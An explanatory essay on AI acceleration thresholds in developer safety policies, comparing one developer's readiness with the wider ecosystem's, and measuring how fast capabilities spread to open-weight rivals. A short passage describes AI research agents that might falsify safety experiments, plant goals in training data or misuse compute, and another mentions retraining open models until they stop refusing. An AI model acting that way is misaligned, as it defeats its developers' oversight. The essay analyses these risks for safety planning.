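# Whose Readiness Counts When AI Speeds Up AI Research: One Developer's or the Whole Ecosystem's?

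## What is an AI acceleration threshold, and readiness for what?

AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. Improving a large model means writing code, running experiments, reading the results and fixing what broke, and current models can do a good deal of that work. At Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, much of this help comes from models that nobody outside the company can use. Using a model inside the company that developed it is called internal deployment, whether or not the company ever releases the model.

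In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how AI's help with AI research compounds. A model that takes over a large share of coding and experiments brings its successor forward. The successor does more of the work, so the next model arrives sooner still, and each round leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build another. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, though some writers keep the term for a system that designs its successor with no human involvement.

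There is some data on how far this feedback loop has progressed. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Human researchers still run the process. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check all of this.

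### Why speed counts as a danger

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking its models' dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, lists the usual parts: identify the capability levels at which a model could do severe harm without precautions, test whether models have reached them, prepare the precautions, and involve outsiders where appropriate. Most of the levels concern capabilities that can hurt people directly, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems.

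An acceleration threshold is a level of AI-driven speedup in AI research at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Faster research does not by itself harm anyone, but developers include this threshold because faster research could bring the other dangers they track sooner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that automated AI research could make all the other threats on the company's list develop very quickly. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the acceleration of progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase."

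Suppose the pace of AI progress doubles, so that a model able to walk a novice through making a dangerous pathogen is one year away instead of two. The DNA order screening, vaccine work and legislation that people had planned for the second year will not automatically happen sooner.

The developers do not all worry about the same party being unprepared. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI worries that new capabilities and risks will emerge too fast for "our current oversight practices", meaning OpenAI's own. Google worries about how the theft of a research-accelerating model would affect society's ability to adapt to powerful AI and govern it.

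### Where three developers draw the line

The table condenses the thresholds. OpenAI's wording may change, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

| Policy | Level | What crosses it | What the developer then plans or recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Automated R&D | Models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automated research | Ambitious security research, logging of all critical AI-development activity, alignment assessments, externally reviewed risk reports |
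| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | High | The model's effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Security controls at OpenAI's "High" standard |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
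| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Security level 3 |
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Automation level 1 | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Security level 4 |

Google's security levels follow a scale from the research institute RAND for protecting a model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy. Anthropic's entry lists only what the company plans to do itself. The company separately recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry.

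The thresholds measure different things. OpenAI's High level is based on how much a model helps researchers, so a good enough assistant crosses it even if models improve no faster than before. The others are based on the pace of progress or on whether people are still needed. For pace, Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, OpenAI's is a quintupling, and Google's is a "substantial" acceleration, for which it gives no number.

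A forum post titled *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes the gap between two and five, objecting that the fivefold test lets about three years' worth of progress accumulate before anyone has to stop. That figure is right if "several months" means about seven, since seven months at five times the 2024 pace contain thirty-five months of progress. But OpenAI doesn't specify the number of months, and its other test for the same level, the superhuman research agent, could be met earlier. The post's complaint that OpenAI never defines a "generational" improvement seems harder to answer, because the framework gives only one example, the step from its o1 model to o3.

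### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic considers its threshold met if either of two tests is met. One test requires that the models be able to fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. Models that could do the whole job for three times the cost of the staff would therefore meet the test. A laboratory that still needed a few people to decide which experiments were worth running would not meet it, even if its models did nearly everything else and however fast its research was moving.

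The second test covers that laboratory. It requires that Anthropic observe or expect a doubling in the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, relative to both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest extended progress it has seen without them. "Extended" means over at least three model generations, so one unusually good release does not set the baseline. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continued.

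The word "expects" allows a developer to act before the faster models exist. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a company filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of such an expectation.

Anthropic uses an example to clarify what doubling the rate of progress means. In an ordinary year, developers train with 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms get 3 times as much out of each unit of it. The result is a 9-fold "effective scaleup", meaning the new model is about as good as one trained with the old methods and 9 times the computing power. A second ordinary year multiplies this by 9 again.

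- One year at the baseline rate: 3 × 3 = 9
- Two years at the baseline rate: 9 × 9 = 81

Double the rate of progress means two ordinary years in one, and therefore an 81-fold scaleup in twelve months. It does not mean 18-fold. Progress here works like compound interest, where each year multiplies what the last one left. (By the same reckoning, a full year at OpenAI's fivefold pace would be 9 multiplied by itself five times over, or about 59,000-fold.)

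The example also shows how much AI would have to contribute. If computing power still grows only 3-fold in the year, because chips and data centres take time to build, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. If instead algorithms improve by their usual factor of 3 and the company buys 27 times the computing power, the total is again 81, but the test fails because AI did not cause the doubling.

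A doubling of progress is also different from a doubling of researchers' productivity. The wording that took effect in February 2026, about compressing two years of progress into one, could mean either. Anthropic (2026) specified in April that it meant progress in aggregate capabilities. The two can differ widely because a researcher who writes code ten times faster still has to wait for the same training run. According to The Indian Express, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times the old rate. The productivity figure comes from informal polls, which are weak evidence, and it concerns the newest model, whereas the scores cover a whole year. Still, a gap that large is a good reason not to infer one number from the other.

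### When a steady pace does not count

In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold again to address a case that had come up in discussion. In this case, overall progress is constant or even slowing, but Anthropic estimates that it is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic says this would not cross the threshold.

Suppose, for illustration, that the fastest pace of progress before AI began to help was 9-fold a year. The easy ideas then run out, and people working without AI would manage only 3-fold, but AI tools keep the pace at 9-fold. Since 9 is 3 × 3, AI has doubled the rate compared with what would have happened without it, but the rate is no faster than the earlier record. Anthropic requires a doubling against both, so the threshold isn't crossed until the pace reaches 81-fold a year (9 × 9).

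Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If the factors slowing research keep offsetting what AI adds, there is a strong argument that the trend will continue without speeding up. The company concedes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize."

The exclusion makes sense if the worry is that people outside the laboratory will have less time between one capability and the next. In the excluded cases they have as much time as before, though that may never have been enough. It is harder to justify if the worry is theft. A model that doubles its owner's pace is worth stealing whether the owner's overall progress is rising or flat, because the thief gets the same research tool either way.

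### One laboratory's readiness and everyone else's

A hypothetical laboratory has done everything it planned to do at its threshold. Its newest model, which earlier models helped build, can find unknown flaws in common software and write working attacks on them without human help. The laboratory keeps the weights on a sealed-off computing cluster, records every session, blocks dangerous requests and gives only vetted security teams access to the model's full abilities. It has also tested the model extensively for alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its makers intended. This laboratory scores high on developer readiness, meaning how well one developer can secure, monitor, align and restrict the models it builds. Some of these measures already exist. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive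 models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Eight months later, another company publishes a model with the same skill at attacking software. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Nobody broke into the first laboratory. The second company may have worked out the methods itself, or it may have used distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities.

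The eight months are the diffusion lag, the calendar time between when the first developer reaches a capability and when it becomes available elsewhere. The figure is only an illustration, but a plausible one. Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says a few months often separate the leading American companies and Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to twelve months. He was speaking of rival developers in general, and a model that anyone can download could arrive sooner or later than those gaps suggest.

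From that day, the first laboratory's precautions still work, but they no longer determine what happens. An attacker can run the downloaded model on his own machines, where the laboratory can't read logs or close his account, and he can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The outcome now depends on whether hospitals, banks and the volunteers who maintain shared software have found and fixed the flaws. Preparation time is the calendar time that defenders and governments need, after a capability is first shown, to become able to handle it. If they need a year and the open-weight model comes out after eight months, they are exposed for four months, or longer if the laboratory kept quiet about the capability at first.

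The ecosystem includes every frontier and open-weight developer, the governments that oversee them, and the defenders and institutions that absorb the effects. Ecosystem readiness is how well these parties can handle a capability by the time anyone other than its first developer has it. In the example, the laboratory is ready but the ecosystem is not.

The same example shows the difference between two ways of measuring the laboratory's risk. Absolute risk is the risk its models pose after safeguards, whatever other developers do. Marginal risk is what its models add to the risk that other developers' models already pose. When the open-weight model appears, the laboratory's absolute risk doesn't change. Its marginal risk probably falls, even though the world is no safer, because an attacker now has an easier option.

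The laboratory's care still helped, because it gave the vetted security teams eight months to repair software. But the laboratory cannot install those repairs in hospitals it doesn't run, and it may not know what its rivals are doing. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI writes that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards.

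An AI acceleration threshold marks when a developer needs stronger safeguards. It doesn't specify what those safeguards must be good enough for, or whose readiness they should be judged against. A developer that judges them against its own readiness can check whether it is ready and act on the result, but it risks speeding ahead into a world that cannot cope with what follows. Judging them against the ecosystem's readiness takes that risk into account, but makes the developer's next step depend on governments, rivals and defenders it does not control.

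## Why might one well-prepared developer not be enough?

Whether a developer's own readiness is enough depends on what might go wrong. A developer can do more than anyone else to stop its own models from sabotaging its work, but it can do far less about someone who attacks a hospital with another company's model, and it can't make a parliament pass a law sooner.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, similarly separates the risks of handing AI research to AI agents from the risks of capabilities improving very fast. The risks of fast improvement are worth splitting in two, making three hazards in total, because criminals who get hold of a new capability and governments that can't keep up with events call for different preparations.

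### Who has to be ready for what

Sabotage and loss of control begin inside a laboratory. If the AI agents helping to build the next model have aims the staff never intended, they could falsify safety experiments, plant dangerous goals in training data, or use the company's computers for unapproved research. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers maintain a thorough understanding of how their systems are trained and tested, even when agents do most of the work, and have tools to catch agents misusing computing power. Outsiders can check some of these measures, but only the laboratory can carry them out, so protection against these risks depends on each developer's own readiness.

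Misuse is different because, once several developers have a dangerous capability, an attacker can choose whichever version is easiest to get and to strip of its safeguards. The least careful holder therefore determines how hard the capability is to obtain, while the damage an attacker can do with it depends on the defenders. The leader's security still matters because a capability can spread when someone steals it from the leader. Clymer and colleagues point out that a stolen research model is especially dangerous because the thieves can use it to build stronger systems without first recruiting talented researchers.

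Rapid progress can also cause upheaval even if no model misbehaves and no criminal gets hold of one. Anthropic lists energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as fields where fast automated research could threaten international security or rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. A country that suddenly fell behind in weapons would have a reason to panic even if its rival's laboratories were secure. Readiness for this hazard depends on how quickly legislatures, courts, armed forces and diplomats can understand a change and respond to it.

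### Weakest links and best shots

Protection from an AI catastrophe is what economists call a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount for everyone, and under the best-shot rule, the largest one does.

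In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian illustrates the rules with a city under attack. If the city has one wall whose strength depends on the builders' combined work, their efforts add up. If the wall varies in height, the attackers come over at the lowest point. If there are several walls, only the highest matters.

Suppose five developers put 9, 5, 5, 5 and 2 units of effort into safety. The sum is 26, the minimum is 2 and the maximum is 9. If the most careful developer raises its effort to 10, the sum becomes 27 and the maximum becomes 10, but the minimum is still 2.

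Preventing misuse of a capability that all five developers hold is close to the weakest-link case. Finding a flaw in widely used software and writing the repair is a best-shot problem, because one good team can do it for everyone. Installing the repair is closer to a sum, because each hospital that installs it protects its own patients. So a well-prepared leading developer can help a great deal with some parts of defence and hardly at all with others.

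People tend to provide too little of a public good because they hope others will do it for them. Hirshleifer found this problem much milder under the weakest-link rule, where no one can rely on others to make up for his own shortfall, and worse under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, ran experiments on all three rules, and the results strongly supported the theory.

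The encouragement depends on the parties caring about safety to a similar degree. Varian shows that when they don't, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of reliability in a weakest-link system, and the others gain nothing by exceeding it. He also finds that such a system becomes less reliable as more parties with differing costs join, because a larger group is more likely to include a party for whom care is very expensive. A rival developer that is short of money and badly behind would fit that description. Anthropic similarly worries that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

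Varian's remedy is to set a common standard of care and make anyone who falls short of it pay for the damage. Making a party pay whenever the system fails, however careful that party was, doesn't in general produce the right amount of effort in a weakest-link system. This is an argument for rules that bind all developers, which no single company can write.

The analogy fits badly in several places. An attacker gains nothing by targeting a company with a weak model, so that company isn't a low point in the wall even if it has no safeguards. Only developers that have reached the dangerous capability count, so the list changes from month to month. When the leader first reaches that capability, it is the only developer on the list, and only its own readiness matters.

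A strict minimum is also too pessimistic about accidents. If each laboratory has its own chance of losing control of a model, making any of them safer helps a little, even one that isn't the least safe. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) treats Hirshleifer's two rules as the extremes of a range that includes "weaker-link" goods, where the poorest contributions matter most but others also count. Sabotage seems to fit this weaker-link category.

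The balance of power hardly fits these models, which are about how much of a good thing people will provide. A developer that builds very powerful AI systems with great care may still make other countries less secure.

### The chance that at least one developer fails

For sabotage, ordinary probability does better than a strict minimum. If each developer has some chance of a catastrophic failure over a given period, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

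1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the first developer's risk, p₂ the second's, and so on. The product is the chance that everybody gets through safely.

Suppose the leading developer has a 1% risk of failure and each of four rivals has a 5% risk, where the figures are invented and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of the five fails is then 1 − (0.99 × 0.95⁴), or about 19.4%. Eliminating the leader's risk entirely would reduce that only to 18.5%.

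Lowering a single rival's risk to the leader's original 1% would cut the total to 16.0%, about four times as large an improvement. If all four rivals matched that 1%, the total would be 4.9%. On these numbers, the leader should spend its next hour of safety work on something its rivals can use. A published technique that cut each rival's risk from 5% to 3% would lower the total to 12.4%, even if it made the leader no safer.

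Independence is a strong assumption, because developers use similar training methods and a hidden flaw in a shared method could make them fail together. In the extreme case, where every failure by one developer coincides with a failure by all the less careful ones, the total risk is the worst developer's 5%. That is much lower than 19.4%, but perfecting the leader wouldn't reduce it.

A bigger problem is that the formula treats all failures as equally bad. The leader's models are the most capable, so losing control of one could do more harm. If the rivals' models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, their risks would drop out of the product and the leader's 1% would be the entire risk. How much the leader's readiness matters therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the leader is.

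### How long defenders are exposed

With misuse, the timing matters as much as the number of careless developers. The time for which defenders are exposed, four months in the earlier example of the open-weight model, is

unprepared interval = preparation time − diffusion lag

or zero if the lag is longer. Clymer and colleagues reason in much the same way. They write that society's protective measures depend on how much time passes between a laboratory's disclosing a capability to governments and malicious or irresponsible actors' getting it.

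Suppose the leader reaches a capability at month 12 and rivals reach it at month 16. If defenders need nine months from month 12 to prepare, they are ready at month 21, after five months of exposure to rivals' use of the capability. The table shows what happens when different parties double their speed. All the numbers are invented.

| Who doubles their speed | Leader has it | Rivals have it | Defenders are ready | Unprepared interval |
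|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 12 | Month 16 | Month 21 | 5 months |
| The leader only | Month 6 | Month 16 | Month 15 | None, with a month to spare |
| All developers | Month 6 | Month 8 | Month 15 | 7 months |
| All developers and the defenders | Month 6 | Month 8 | Month 10.5 | 2.5 months |

In the second row, only the leader speeds up, and the world is better prepared for misuse than it would be without the speedup, because defenders see the capability six months sooner and rivals get it no sooner. The dangerous case is the third row, where everybody's research speeds up and defence doesn't. An acceleration threshold that measures only the leader's pace gives the same result for both cases, since the leader reaches the capability at month 6 in each.

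The good result in the second row depends on the leader showing defenders the capability as soon as it exists. If the leader used the model internally for three months before telling anyone, defenders would not be ready until month 18, two months too late. Clymer and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the American and British government AI institutes had no mechanism for tracking models that companies used only internally.

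It also assumes that the leader's progress doesn't help its rivals. If leaks, imitation or distillation brought them to the capability two months sooner, at month 14, the spare month would become a month of exposure. The actual lag has to be measured, and it may differ between capabilities.

Defenders can also fall behind when new dangerous capabilities arrive faster than they can prepare for them. Suppose the leader produces one every twelve months, rivals follow four months later, and defenders need nine months to prepare for each, one at a time. They are exposed for five months each time. If all developers double their pace, a new capability arrives every six months and rivals follow two months later, but preparation still takes nine months. Defenders are then exposed for seven months after the first capability spreads, ten after the second and thirteen after the third. Because the delay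 grows with each capability, one that was tolerable once may not be tolerable when it keeps recurring.

Slowing the spread of a capability doesn't always help defenders. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that its spread can strengthen defences against misuse, and they are unsure whether attack or defence has the advantage across different risks. A security team may need to use a model to learn what it can do. Giving vetted teams early access allows this without releasing the model to everyone.

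### What aligned AI leaves unsettled

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that a developer who has aligned its own models can leave some of the remaining problems to defenders and governments, because AI will speed them up too, but that this approach is badly wrong for other problems. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

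"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" imagines the technology and events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a decade. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Nothing important would change if people sped up by the same factor, but they don't. It would be more like living through the century at its normal pace with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

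Some institutions are slow because of their own rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key American meeting on authorizing the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was a rule that the regulator announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, which a better vaccine model would not have changed.

They agree that people can leave some work for later. If AI will soon be far better at finding drugs, searching for them by hand today has limited value. But some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and then control superintelligence once it exists. Other problems need years of preparation because new treaties take years to negotiate and officials need time to learn enough to make good decisions. People are also setting precedents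 now, such as the laws on autonomous weapons, which could influence how many of these weapons countries build later.

Their most interesting example is a bargain that is possible only before anyone knows who will get superintelligence first. The United States and China could agree that whichever does will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to sign. Aligned AI could help draft the agreement, but it can't restore the uncertainty that made both sides willing to sign.

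The argument holds even if the forecast of a century of progress in a decade is much too high, because it depends only on technology speeding up more than institutions do. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI advisers to improve decisions, which would narrow the gap, but people would have to build, test and trust those advisers in time. A developer could meet every security and alignment standard without any government having done this.

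### Could a growing lead make the leader's readiness decisive?

There is still a serious case for concentrating on the leader. The calculations about rivals apply only if rivals matter, and they might not. If the first company to automate its research pulls far enough ahead, its models may be the only ones capable of causing a catastrophe, and everyone else's safety would depend on how well that company had prepared.

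Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even a fairly gradual speedup could let one project gain enough advantage to dominate the world. According to a later piece, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, this is because as progress speeds up, the calendar lead needed for dominance may shrink in proportion, to between 0.3 and 3 years, and leads of that size are fairly common.

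A fixed head start can become a growing lead if growth rates keep rising. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example of two economies on the same growth curve, with one a single period ahead. Under ordinary exponential growth, the leader stays larger by a constant factor. But if an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), its growth rate keeps rising. The leader's size is then e^((t+1)²), which is e^(2t+1) times the other's. The leader is about 20 times as large at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2.

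The follower in this example is always one period behind. If a period is four months, rivals reach each of the leader's capabilities four months after it does, and defenders have only those four months to prepare. The leader's advantage in power can therefore grow enormously while its lead in time stays the same. The leader's readiness would settle the misuse problem only if the leader used its greater power to protect everyone else quickly or to stop the others from catching up.

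A long lead could help with safety inside the leading laboratory too. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* presents a tight race as the most dangerous situation, because each side would abandon caution for fear of the other. On this view, every month of lead gives the leader another month to be careful. That seems right, although a company with a comfortable lead may also use the time to extend it.

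The strongest reason to doubt that one well-prepared developer is enough is that others may copy its technology. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) tentatively concludes that accelerating growth is likely to let a leading country produce nearly all of the world's output only if that country makes a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a chart of how performance improved with computing power, made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Selling access to a model also lets others train their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation.

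A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI had replaced the human researchers, because no human would know the secrets. This would remove one important way for rivals to catch up, but they could still use distillation from a product on sale or work out the same ideas themselves.

Forethought also considers a single company that might automate AI research first, then secure its lead by buying most of the world's AI computing power, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging rivals. To outproduce everyone else, it would then need factories and machines as well. If it started with $1 trillion worth, it would have to double that stock every month for nine months to pass the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Forethought considers this unlikely but plausible. A company could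 control all the most dangerous models long before then, so its readiness could become decisive even if it didn't own most of the world economy.

Everyone else's readiness still matters, because a lead large enough to make rivals unimportant also gives the leader power that rivals, courts and voters might be unable to check. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, warns in the European Center for Populism Studies interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that compressing decades of development into years could leave democratic institutions unable to adapt.

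Good developer readiness doesn't remove this danger and could make it worse. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how AI that reliably follows its controller's commands could replace them. Even if a model is perfectly secured against theft and does exactly what its owner wants, the owner could still misuse it.

Clymer and colleagues accept that spreading capabilities more widely can reduce the concentration of power. They still favour caution about models that can rapidly improve enough to cause extreme catastrophes, until somebody demonstrates that society can withstand attacks that use them. Both concerns seem justified. Restricting such a model to one company gives defenders time, but it also requires an outside body that can see what the company is doing and stop it. The company can give that body access, but can't give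 it independence or legal powers.

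## How quickly do capabilities spread beyond the developer that reaches them first?

The timetable in the last section put rivals four months behind the leader. That number was invented, but it is close to what researchers measured in 2026. Most of their estimates for open-weight models fall between four and seven months. The estimates depend a good deal on what counts as being behind, and none covers unreleased models.

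### Models can spread, and so can automated research

Fast research at one developer produces stronger models, and others may obtain similar ones. The ability to automate AI research can also spread. A shortage of computing power hinders automating research with a model much more than it hinders using a dangerous model.

Using a finished model is cheap. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a report by the British government's AI Security Institute, one long attempt at breaking into a simulated company network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and about $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

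The largest open-weight models won't run on a laptop, but an attacker can rent machines that are big enough. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, a copy takes up 1.4 terabytes of memory. Smaller models also soon catch up. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

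Automated research needs computing power to run both the AI researchers and the experiments they design. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) attributes most of AI laboratories' spending on computing power to experiments. It also estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

Suppose a leader can run 1,000 experiments a week and a follower with a tenth of the computing power can run 100. A copy of the leader's best research model would help the follower choose better experiments and write the code faster, but the follower could still run only about 100 a week. Its research would move faster than before, but still more slowly than the leader's.

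A shortage of chips would matter less if better software alone could drive progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which AI keeps improving AI software, which could produce very rapid gains without more chips. A follower could then start its own loop on the chips it already has, though nobody knows whether a tenth of the leader's computing power would be enough.

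People who must cope with misuse should watch how fast the models themselves spread. For governments worried about the balance of power, the spread of automated research matters at least as much, and the need for computing power probably slows it more than it slows the spread of models.

### Measuring how far followers are behind

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, the researchers found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day, and counted the time since then as the lag.

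This rule can make the lag look short. Suppose a closed model comes out in January, nothing beats it until May, and an open-weight model matches it in June. Epoch AI's method counts the open-weight model as about one month behind, because the January model was the best in the world until May. But a defender who started preparing in January had five months before the open-weight model came out.

The four-month average lag also depends on the statistical test. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it ranks higher in at least 5% of the simulated re-estimates of the scores, so a model that is probably still somewhat worse can qualify. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average lag to six months.

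Epoch AI also measured the capability gap, which averaged 8 points on the index. It compares this to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. A follower four months behind may therefore still need to make about eight months' worth of progress at the recent pace.

Public benchmarks probably also overstate how capable open-weight models are, because developers seem to tune these models more heavily to the published tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use copies of open-weight models hosted by outside companies, and a badly run copy scores worse than the original.

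AISI found that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months on cyberattacks, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier.

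The seven-month figure comes from simulated network attacks. One of them is a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations. When a model stalls partway, it may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may be bad at following a long plan. The simulations also have no defenders trying to stop the attack.

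AISI warns that its results don't support inferences about capabilities other than cyber. The lag could be quite different in biology or AI research, which matters for any threshold meant to cover those areas. AISI also doubts that the figures predict how soon open-weight models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever seen.

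An early indication of how quickly capabilities spread came in July from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable models managed to run code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, on an average of 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 did not manage it on any.

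On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It still completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker can retry after a failure.

Kimi K3 did far better at other work. Axios reports that in blind comparisons run by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. A single number for how far Kimi K3 is behind would hide this difference. CAISI, the American institute, judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed models.

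More recent measurements are at the upper end of the range. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind in cyber capability. In September it found open-weight models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a skill they probably didn't gain through theft.

Comparing countries gives a similar average lag but a wider range. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of between four and fourteen months. This is a separate measure from the lag for open-weight models, because American companies have released some open-weight models and Chinese companies have kept some models closed.

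Most of these measurements are backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the capabilities the follower has today, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capabilities. Defenders need to know the forward-looking gap, but nobody can measure it until the follower reaches that level.

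The two can differ a lot after a big jump. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, the first closed model to match GLM-5.2's score of 51 on another composite index. By then, however, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long an open-weight model would take to get from 51 to 60.

### Catching up independently

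A follower can reach a capability without help from the leader because the computing power it requires keeps falling. Researchers find better algorithms and prepare better training data, so a later developer can match an old result with a fraction of the computing power it first took.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a short analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to measure how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls. It groups models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on a composite index. At each level, it tracks the least computing power used so far to train a model that good, and fits a line through those records. The weighted average across levels is a roughly 60-fold fall per year, and the median is 16-fold.

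The standard earlier estimate, a threefold fall per year, covered only pre-training (the first and broadest stage of training) from 2012 to 2023. The new figures also include later stages, such as training a model to reason, and whatever followers gained from distillation. They measure the resources others need to catch up, not how fast the leader's own algorithms improve.

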